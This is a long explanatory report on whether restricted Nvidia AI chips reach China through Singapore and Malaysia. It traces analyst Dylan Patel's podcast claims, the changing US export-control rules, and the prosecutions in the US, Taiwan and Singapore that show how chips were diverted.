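# Dylan Patel's claim that restricted Nvidia chips reach China through Singapore and Malaysia

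## What did Dylan Patel say, and what did US rules forbid?

Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, is often cited for the claim that Nvidia AI chips reach China through Singapore and Malaysia although US law forbids it. He gave the fuller version, with numbers and with rented cloud computing added, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2025. The official text is Fridman's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. People who repeat the claim usually trace it to the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Patel mentioned Singapore and Malaysia in October 2024, but only as an aside while arguing that US controls on AI chips worked quite well.

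Patel founded and runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories, data centres and AI chips. In the March 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he said that roughly 60 per cent of the firm's business comes from the industry, including AI labs, cloud companies and chipmakers, and 40 per cent from hedge funds.

### The chip controls

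The chips are GPUs, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia makes most of them. US export controls require a licence before certain goods go to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, exceeded both. Nvidia soon had a permitted chip from the H100's 2022 generation, Hopper. This was the H800, which Gregory Allen described in testimony to Congress as a degraded H100 that Nvidia developed for China to comply with the new rules. It computed as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips were slower. Patel explained to Fridman that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company,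 found ways to work around the slow links.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023, a date that NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) also gives. The new test leaves out the links and is based only on two measures of computing. "Total processing performance" is the chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. "Performance density" is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, or 15,831 ÷ 814 = 19.4 for the H100. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) summarises the rule as blocking a chip if the total exceeds 4,800 or the density exceeds 5.92. The H100's figures are more than three times these limits.

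Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both thresholds, which allowed it to sell the chip to China in 2024. It reduced the computing speed, kept the H100's links, and added more and faster memory than the H100 has. Memory does not affect either number, but it matters a lot for running a finished model, as opposed to training one.

A Hopper chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of smuggling unless we know which model it is and when it arrived. In *DeepSeek Debates*, for example, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but warned against treating these as 50,000 H100s. They counted about 10,000 H800s, which could lawfully be exported to China until late 2023, and about 10,000 H100s, which were already banned. The rest are presumably H20s. The total is also uncertain, since NSDPI, a policy institute at the University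 of Virginia, called reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases unsubstantiated.

The rules have changed since then. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, cite the US commerce secretary's explanation that China wanted Nvidia chips in return for restarting shipments of rare earths and magnets. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for the H200, an H100 with more memory. Blackwell chips, the next generation, were still barred from direct sale to China in March 2026. That month, The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) described how ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was using 36,000 of them in Malaysia.

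### Why re-export was illegal and renting was not

The controls still apply after the first sale. If a company in Singapore buys an H100 and ships it to Shenzhen, US law treats the second shipment as a re-export and requires a licence for it, just as it would for a sale from California. But until 2025, buyers in Singapore and Malaysia had what Patel and colleagues call "unfettered access" to these chips. A smuggler could therefore buy them lawfully and break the law only by shipping them on to China, after the American seller had lost track of them.

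Renting involves no such step, because the chip stays where it is. A Chinese company pays a cloud provider, sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and gets the results back the same way. In 2023 BIS wrote that it was worried China might use "IaaS solutions" to get around the controls, and that it was still deciding how to respond. IaaS, short for "infrastructure as a service", is the industry's name for this kind of rental. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reasonably takes BIS's statement as an acknowledgement that the chip rules did not cover rental.

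BIS tried to restrict both routes with the AI diffusion rule, which it published on 13 January 2025. The rule let the United States and 18 allies buy chips freely and barred sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, including Singapore and Malaysia, got a quota of about 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027, with separate, larger allowances for companies that passed a security review. A customer could also buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota. Patel and colleagues called this exemption a loophole because smugglers who bought in small lots could continue as before, though they would leave more of a paper trail.

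The rule's effect on renting is less clear, and specialists described it differently at the time. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from the policy podcast ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said the rule did not cover remote access by Chinese companies, but *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with closing gaps in cloud access. The two accounts conflict less if training the largest models is considered separately from other uses of rented chips. BIS set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, about twice what Meta used to train its largest Llama model of the day, and aimed to stop Chinese customers from training closed models above that size on rented chips. Renting chips to run models stayed legal. ByteDance could keep using American clouds, and Patel and colleagues thought this was "by design" because Washington can later cut off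 a customer that depends on US providers.

The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. The Trump administration revoked it about a week before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The older ban on supplying China stayed in force, and O'Melveny, another law firm, told clients to expect aggressive enforcement of it. So re-exporting a restricted chip to China was still a violation, but renting one abroad generally was not. According to The Daily Perspective, both Nvidia and the US authorities regard ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia as lawful.

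### October 2024: "quite small"

Dylan Patel's first interview with Dwarkesh Patel took place under the October 2023 rules, before anyone outside government had seen the diffusion rule. Dwarkesh Patel asked how many chips China had and how many it could get. Dylan Patel answered by distinguishing chipmaking machines from the chips themselves.

Patel thought the controls on chipmaking machines were failing. China had recently accounted for about 48 per cent of revenue at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography equipment, and about 45 per cent at Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. But he said finished chips were "being controlled quite effectively, I think." GPUs were going to China through Singapore, Malaysia and other Asian countries, he said, but "the amount you can smuggle is quite small."

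He did not quantify that amount. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that China was still getting more than a million Nvidia GPUs a year. He meant mainly the legal H20, with other Hopper chips "getting in through other means".

The popular version of Dylan Patel's view may come partly from the host, Dwarkesh Patel. Shortly after the remark about Singapore and Malaysia, Dwarkesh told the other guest, Jon Y of the YouTube channel Asianometry, that Dylan seemed to think the export controls were "kind of a failure". But Dylan had just been complaining about chipmaking equipment. He thought the restrictions were backwards because China could buy the tools to make better chips than the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell there. Combining the host's summary with the remark about Singapore and Malaysia produces something close to the claim that now circulates.

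Even so, Patel did not think China was short of chips. He argued that if Beijing gathered the foreign GPUs it could already obtain under one company, that company could match the computing power of any single American lab in 2025 and 2026 "just from foreign chips". His argument relies far more on the million legal H20s than on smuggled chips.

Malaysia came up again about an hour later, when the discussion turned to data centre growth. Patel said that the country would have more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity the following year and that this was "mostly ByteDance". By his rule of thumb, an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so a gigawatt could supply roughly 700,000 to 830,000 of them. He did not call this smuggling, and under the rules of the time he had no reason to if the chips stayed in Malaysia and ByteDance was renting them.

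### January 2025: a harsher verdict

Three months later, Patel's published view was noticeably less relaxed. In a 15 January article on the diffusion rule, he and his colleagues wrote that the controls on semiconductor manufacturing still had "some loopholes" but that those on AI chips "were much more Swiss Cheese". This nearly reversed his October ranking. The change may be partly because BIS had tightened some of the manufacturing controls in December, and is surely partly because he and his colleagues counted more things as loopholes in the article.

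The first gap described in "Swiss Cheese" is smuggling. "Bad actors" had re-exported restricted GPUs to China from countries that could buy them freely, and Chinese clouds and marketplaces were offering a "meaningful number" of H100s. The article then adds over a million chips that Nvidia and its competitors had designed to fit under the thresholds, and the GPUs that ByteDance and others rented abroad. Only the smuggling was illegal. Reading the article as a statement about smuggling alone makes the smuggling seem much larger than the article supports, and "Swiss Cheese" itself notes "considerable debate" over how much illicit re-export was going on.

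The shell companies in the popular version of the claim also have a source here, but Patel and colleagues were writing about Huawei, the Chinese technology company. They said it had bought chips and chipmaking tools through "an extremely complicated web" of shell companies, and they expected GPU smugglers to exploit the small-order exemption in a similar way. In a talk later that year, summarised by AI Engineer, Patel alleged that Huawei had used a cryptocurrency-mining company to get its own AI chips made in Taiwan. If true, that is a serious evasion of US controls, but it concerns the manufacture of Huawei's chips, not the resale of Nvidia's.

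In his opening answer on ChinaTalk that same January, Patel described how China still got computing power. He talked about renting, and said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity, some of it belonging to Microsoft and Oracle and a lot of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He did not mention smuggled chips. Another guest, the technology policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich, called renting "virtual access" and smuggling "physical diversion". Patel did not keep the two separate, which caused some confusion a few weeks later.

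### February 2025: the claim with numbers

Patel appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast with Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. The official transcript, made by human transcribers, attributes the remarks on smuggling to Patel, though some automatic transcripts attribute them to Lambert. Fridman asked how much smuggling was feasible, and Patel began by saying there were "a few angles" to it. The official transcript puts the word "smuggling" in quotation marks.

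Patel's first example was ByteDance, which he called "arguably" the largest smuggler of GPUs for China. He said it had over 500,000 GPUs because "they're all rented from companies around the world", then added that "they also buy a bunch". The two statements cannot both be literally true, and he did not say how many of the chips were rented and how many were bought, or where the purchased ones were. In 2024, US chip rules allowed ByteDance to rent GPUs from Oracle in Malaysia but prohibited shipping purchased H100s to Beijing. Patel counted both renting and buying as smuggling, though he later said the renting had been "completely legal".

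He also told a story about smuggling in the ordinary sense. Someone in the industry had sent him a photograph of a man checking in for a first-class flight from San Francisco to Shanghai or Shenzhen with a boxed Supermicro server. The server would cost $240,000 to $250,000 in the United States and sell for about $300,000 in China, and the ticket would cost $3,000 to $5,000. The story is second-hand, and Patel said this kind of smuggling is small-scale, but the prices explain why people would take the risk.

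When Lambert pressed him on the overall scale, Patel gave a three-part estimate for 2024. Nvidia had made about a million H20s, which it could legally ship to China. Another 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs had reached China through "Singapore, Malaysia, US, wherever". Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. The second figure, which is the one relevant to smuggling, is a SemiAnalysis estimate, stated as "we think" with no method given. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later put the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so Patel's number for a single year is at least not outlandish. He did not attribute all of those GPUs to Southeast Asia, since his list of routes also included "US, wherever".

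He said that companies "spawn up, buy 16 GPUs, 64 GPUs, whatever it is", and send them on. Orders of that size would imply between about 3,000 and 19,000 purchases in a year. He was clearly not giving precise figures, since a few minutes earlier his example had been 16 servers, which would usually contain 128 GPUs in total. Still, either the smuggling involved thousands of small deals or some deals were much larger than his examples.

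Lambert suggested that a trade worth $10 billion would be too big to hide, and Patel agreed that "you can't smuggle $10 billion of GPUs". The trade he described was close to that limit but still under it. A server usually holds eight GPUs, so his US server price works out at about $30,000 per GPU, and 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs would cost roughly $6 billion to $9 billion.

Patel was more careful about Singapore than people who cite him tend to be. He said the country accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but had too little electricity to house that many chips. He said he was not claiming that all the chips went to China, but that a portion did and many went to data centres in Malaysia, including those of Microsoft and Oracle.

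| | Dwarkesh Podcast | Lex Fridman Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Channel | Shipments through Singapore, Malaysia and other Asian countries; separately, data centres in Malaysia | Small companies that buy GPUs and route them on; renting from cloud companies abroad |
| Quantity | Smuggling "quite small", no figure; over a gigawatt in Malaysia in 2025, "mostly ByteDance" | 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs routed to China in 2024; ByteDance has over 500,000, rented and bought |
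| Legality | Treats the shipments as smuggling and the Malaysian data centres as a separate matter | Puts renting under "smuggling" but says it was legal until the diffusion rule |
| His verdict | Chip controls work "quite effectively" | Smuggling will continue, but China will struggle to keep up |

Patel described the law loosely in the second interview. He told Fridman that renting was "just now banned", and then that a Chinese company could still rent clusters of fewer than 2,000 GPUs. The first statement went further than what his own firm had published two weeks before, and the rule would not bind anyone for months. He also put the small-order exemption at 1,500 GPUs instead of 1,699 H100-equivalents. He made these slips while talking fast, but they are a reason to prefer the SemiAnalysis articles on points of law.

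Patel's view of whether the controls would work had changed less than one might infer from the numbers. In February he still expected them to hold China back. He said there would "always be smuggling", enough for China to train models as good as the best at the time and somewhat better. But as the cost of a leading model rose towards $10 billion, he thought the shortage of chips would begin to limit China, mostly in serving models to users. DeepSeek had just stopped taking new registrations because, he said, it did not have enough GPUs to meet demand.

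Later in 2025, Patel turned to whether China could make its own chips. In September, he and his colleagues judged that export controls had held back Chinese chip production, mainly because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity. He had been more critical of the manufacturing controls in October 2024. When he discussed China's chip industry on his return to the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, he talked about lithography machines and domestic factories and did not mention smuggling. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have around ten gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, and said China was not expanding its AI labs' computing power "nearly as fast".

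## What do prosecutions in the United States and Taiwan show about the routes?

US prosecutors have brought at least six cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. Three of them concern companies much like the small buyers Patel described to Fridman, but those companies were in Florida, Texas and California, not Southeast Asia. Malaysia is a transit country in three of the six cases, and Singapore in two. The biggest case involves a single buyer that ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, whereas Patel described many small orders.

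Most of this is still allegation. The known guilty pleas come from two men and one Texas company, in two of the six cases.

### The Tampa case

Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, unsealed an indictment in November 2025 that shows how a small front company could work. Janford Realtor, LLC had an estate agent's name but never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who controlled the company, used it to buy Nvidia GPUs for export to China. They also allege that Brian Raymond supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama, and that more than $3.89 million was wired from China to fund the scheme.

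Janford could buy chips from another American company without an export licence, but it needed one to send them to China, and nobody in the group applied. Prosecutors say the defendants instead wrote fake contracts and lied about where the goods were going.

Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments through Malaysia, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Four In Illegal Nvidia Chip Exports To China*. The next two shipments were to carry 50 separate H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s through Thailand, but law enforcement stopped both.

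The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators found the scheme. They presumably knew about it some time before the arrests, since they blocked the third and fourth exports. The quantities are roughly what Patel described. A batch of 50 H200s is within the range of his examples, and 400 A100s over two exports is larger, but not vastly so.

### The other cases

The table gives the latest reported status of each of the other cases, though some entries may be out of date. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentioned judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not link them to particular defendants.

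| Case | Charges announced | Chips or servers | Value | Transit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | August 2025 | GPUs, in at least 21 shipments | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged |
| Hao Global, Houston | December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | None named in Southeast Asia; some goods went to Hong Kong | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
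| Super Micro servers, New York | March 2026 | Servers with H100s, H200s and B200s | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in about three weeks | Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | March 2026 | Orders for 750 and 500 servers | $170 million for the first order | Thailand (planned) | Three people charged; neither order went through |
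| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | October 2026 | Servers with US-made GPUs | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner charged |
| Keelung, Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers with B300s, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Not reported | Taiwan | Nine people charged |

The ALX Solutions case matches the claim most closely. Two people founded the company near Los Angeles shortly after the October 2022 controls began, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Export records show at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The forwarders never paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators say they found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to get around US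 law.

The Earthmade Computer case is a larger example of the same route. Prosecutors allege that its owner, Greg Lui, bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named acceptable buyers on the paperwork, and moved the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. A shipping company has no obvious need for AI servers, so if the figure is right, these two were probably paying on someone else's behalf. One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, which is a little above the US price Patel gave Fridman.

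The facts are firmer in the Houston case because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The local US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. Hsu falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million that originated in China. Prosecutors accuse another man, Fanyue Gong, of having workers in US warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a route to mainland China, Hong Kong and unspecified other places, so the case is good evidence that smugglers use shell companies but hardly any evidence that chips pass through Singapore or Malaysia.

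US prosecutors can most easily arrest people in the United States, over goods shipped from there. The owners of a Singaporean company that re-exported servers to China would be much harder to bring before a court in Florida. These cases therefore don't show that most of the shell companies are American.

### Dummy servers

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a US manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the general manager of the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker they called a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* contains the fullest public account of a route from order to delivery.

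Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

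Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. This was just before the AI diffusion rule's quotas were due to start, which may explain the hurry. Prosecutors have not said which country Company-1 is in, so the case supports a Southeast Asian route but not specifically one through Singapore or Malaysia.

A buyer of that size must be able to show inspectors the servers. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. According to an outside summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

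The group allegedly set out non-working copies of the servers for an audit in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. At eight GPUs each, that many real servers would hold nearly 17,000 GPUs, equal to about a thousand of Patel's 16-GPU orders. So at least some of the trade seems to have involved very large deals.

Some of the dummies were used again in December 2025, this time for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

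Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). The plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme to divert the servers, but it does not show what the other two men did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the people involved had deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

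### Taiwan's own charges

Patel did not name Taiwan, but his "wherever" could include it. On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, with illegally exporting Super Micro AI servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). The prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city, alleges that 74 of 130 servers containing B300 Blackwell chips reached China. Those 74 servers would contain about 590 GPUs if each held eight.

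In the New York case, the goods stopped at the manufacturer's own site in Taiwan on the way to a buyer elsewhere. Prosecutors in Keelung are treating the export from Taiwan as a crime in itself. If they are correct, a smuggler could get some of Nvidia's newest chips without using a Singaporean or Malaysian company.

### Does the $974 million total hold?

In late 2026, Dennis wrote that prosecutors had named roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers in four US cases. The total combines $510 million from the Super Micro case, $300 million from Earthmade, $160 million from Houston and $3.89 million from Tampa.

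The addition is right, but the four numbers measure different things. The Tampa figure is money wired from China, and the Houston figure includes exports that Hsu only attempted. The Super Micro figure is a minimum covering about three weeks, but Dennis treated it as the part of the $2.5 billion that went to China. About $810 million of the total is hardware that prosecutors say reached China. The true amount in these four cases could easily be higher, depending on what happened to the rest of Company-1's servers.

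The four cases in Dennis's total are also an undercount, since they leave out ALX and Atlanta. EconoTimes counted five cases and 14 defendants but did not name all five cases. Dennis's four account for 11 people, so the fifth could be Atlanta, which has three defendants, or ALX, which has two, if EconoTimes also counted Hao Global itself as a defendant. A sum of what prosecutors have found is a poor guide to how much smuggling there is, because it leaves out everyone they have not caught.

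### Nvidia's position

Nvidia said the March 2026 charges in Atlanta showed "that our due diligence process works well". It said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

The facts of that case support the company. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

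Then English asked the seller to copy the other two defendants on an email about a compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them ran a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread, which it called "odd". The chipmaker, evidently Nvidia, tried to verify the buyer in Thailand but could not. The sale fell through, and so did a second attempt to order 500 servers.

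But "from us" is an important qualification, because Nvidia's screening of its own customers does not necessarily reach a sale two or three steps later. The Tampa group's supplier was in Alabama and Hao Global's was in North Carolina, by Dennis's account, while Company-1 bought from Super Micro. In New York, prosecutors say that senior people at the server maker were working against its compliance team, and outside checks did not stop the trade until a great deal of hardware had shipped. The Keelung charges are also awkward for Nvidia because one of the accused worked at the company. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would create a compliance post reporting to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, according to EconoTimes.

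### A licence requirement for five countries

Until November 2026, sales to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no US licence, so false papers naming a buyer in either country could look normal when the goods left the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also applies to re-exports to these countries and transfers within them. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an "interim final" rule, it applies while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

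Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Some shipments already on their way also get a 30-day grace period.

If the rule had existed earlier, ALX would have needed a licence to send restricted GPUs to freight forwarders in Singapore, even if the chips had stayed there, and Earthmade would have needed one for its servers. I expect the exemption to be the weak point, since so many of the accused companies were American. A smuggler could set up a US parent for a Malaysian buyer, although the reporting condition would at least leave a record. Taiwan is not among the five countries.

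The same rule restricts renting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the computing power of about 758 H100s. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

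## What have Singapore and Malaysia found and done?

Singapore first drew suspicion because Nvidia records so much of its revenue there. Patel told Fridman the share was 20 to 30 per cent, which was about right. Claudia Tan reports in the Straits Times article *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) that Nvidia, in its latest results at the time, attributed 22 per cent of its third-quarter billings to Singapore.

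### Billing and delivery

A billing figure shows where the customer receives the invoice. A multinational can have its Singapore office pay for servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia or Ireland. Nvidia then counts the sale under Singapore, although the servers never went there.

On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Singapore's parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. He said the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country, and that large companies and the government were the main users of the delivered products, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

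If the minister's figure is right, a fifth of Nvidia's chips can't be entering Singapore and then disappearing. But the figure doesn't show where the other goods went, and some of them could have reached China from Malaysia or elsewhere. The minister was also talking only about products that Nvidia sold to Singapore. The companies in Singapore's main criminal case bought servers from manufacturers such as Dell, and in those sales Nvidia's own customer is normally the manufacturer. Both the 22 per cent and the 1 per cent may therefore leave out the sales that matter most here, so neither number is much use for estimating smuggling.

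Patel was wrong that Singapore halted new data centres for 15 years. The government paused approvals in 2019 and began accepting a limited number of applications again in 2022, so the halt lasted about three years. His broader point about electricity still holds. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about $35 billion, and the 22 per cent billed to Singapore would buy very roughly 250,000 GPUs at the $30,000 each implied by Patel's server price. By his rule of thumb for power, they would need 300 to 350 megawatts. In 2024 Singapore announced plans to add at least 300 megawatts of data centre capacity over several years, and the GPUs from that single quarter would have used about all of it.

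### The fraud case

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said at a press conference on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from any government and that Singapore was acting independently (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Claudia Tan wrote that the case came to light after a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. The ministry is better placed to know, but it has a reason to show that Singapore did not act under American pressure.

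Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, and police were investigating 22 individuals and companies in all, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, worked at Aperia, a Singapore technology company. The third was Li Ming, a Chinese national.

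On 6 March, prosecutors added charges and named the suppliers. They accused Wei and Woon of deceiving Dell and Super Micro by promising not to pass the servers to anyone but the authorised end users, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. A week later, they told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). At Patel's US price, that would pay for about 1,600 servers, or 13,000 GPUs if each held eight. This is a lot for a few little-known companies, but only around 5 per cent of the number he thought had reached China in 2024.

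On 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they charged three companies in the Aperia Group and a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, which Li controlled, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). These were the first companies charged in the investigation. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. By then the list of suppliers had grown to include Asus, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*.

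| Defendant | Role | First charged | Allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | February 2025 | Fraud, money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | February 2025 | Fraud, money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | February 2025 | Fraud, fraudulent trading, a computer misuse offence |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | April 2026 | Fraud, money laundering |
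| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II), Luxuriate Your Life | Companies | July 2026 | Fraud by false representation |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | November 2026 | 41 charges over 917 servers |
| Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Companies | November 2026 | Money laundering |

Singapore charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, on 13 November 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. Shi is therefore accused of helping to launder those proceeds, and CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud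 conspiracy* (2026) likewise describes the charges as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison.

The 41 deals averaged about 22 servers, or nearly 180 GPUs at eight per server. They were somewhat larger than the examples Patel gave Fridman, which ranged from 16 GPUs to 16 servers, but of the same general kind. The deals were between companies in Singapore. If Aperia International had promised its suppliers not to pass the servers on, selling them to Superphi could have broken that promise, wherever the servers went next.

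### Why the charge is fraud

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Re-exporting an H100 to China without an American licence is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to obtain the chip is. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to induce people to do something they would not otherwise have done. Dell would presumably have refused the order if the buyer had admitted that the servers were for someone else.

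The charges name the suppliers as the victims. Shanmugam also mentioned declarations to Singapore's agencies, including customs documents, that may have misstated where the servers would end up. Customs opened its own investigation into possible offences under Singapore's trade laws.

Under this approach, prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied about the end user, but they may not need to prove that any chip reached China. A conviction would therefore be good evidence of deception in Singapore but fairly weak evidence that the chips went on to China. Deception could also be harder to prove if a supplier's own staff knew the truth. US prosecutors accuse senior people at Super Micro of helping a different buyer deceive the company's compliance team. A defence lawyer in Singapore might therefore question how much Super Micro relied on what the buyers told it, though this problem doesn't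 affect the Dell charges.

Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said there was some basis for assuming that they had travelled further, but he did not want to speculate. He did not confirm that the servers contained Nvidia chips, saying only that the authorities "assessed" that they might.

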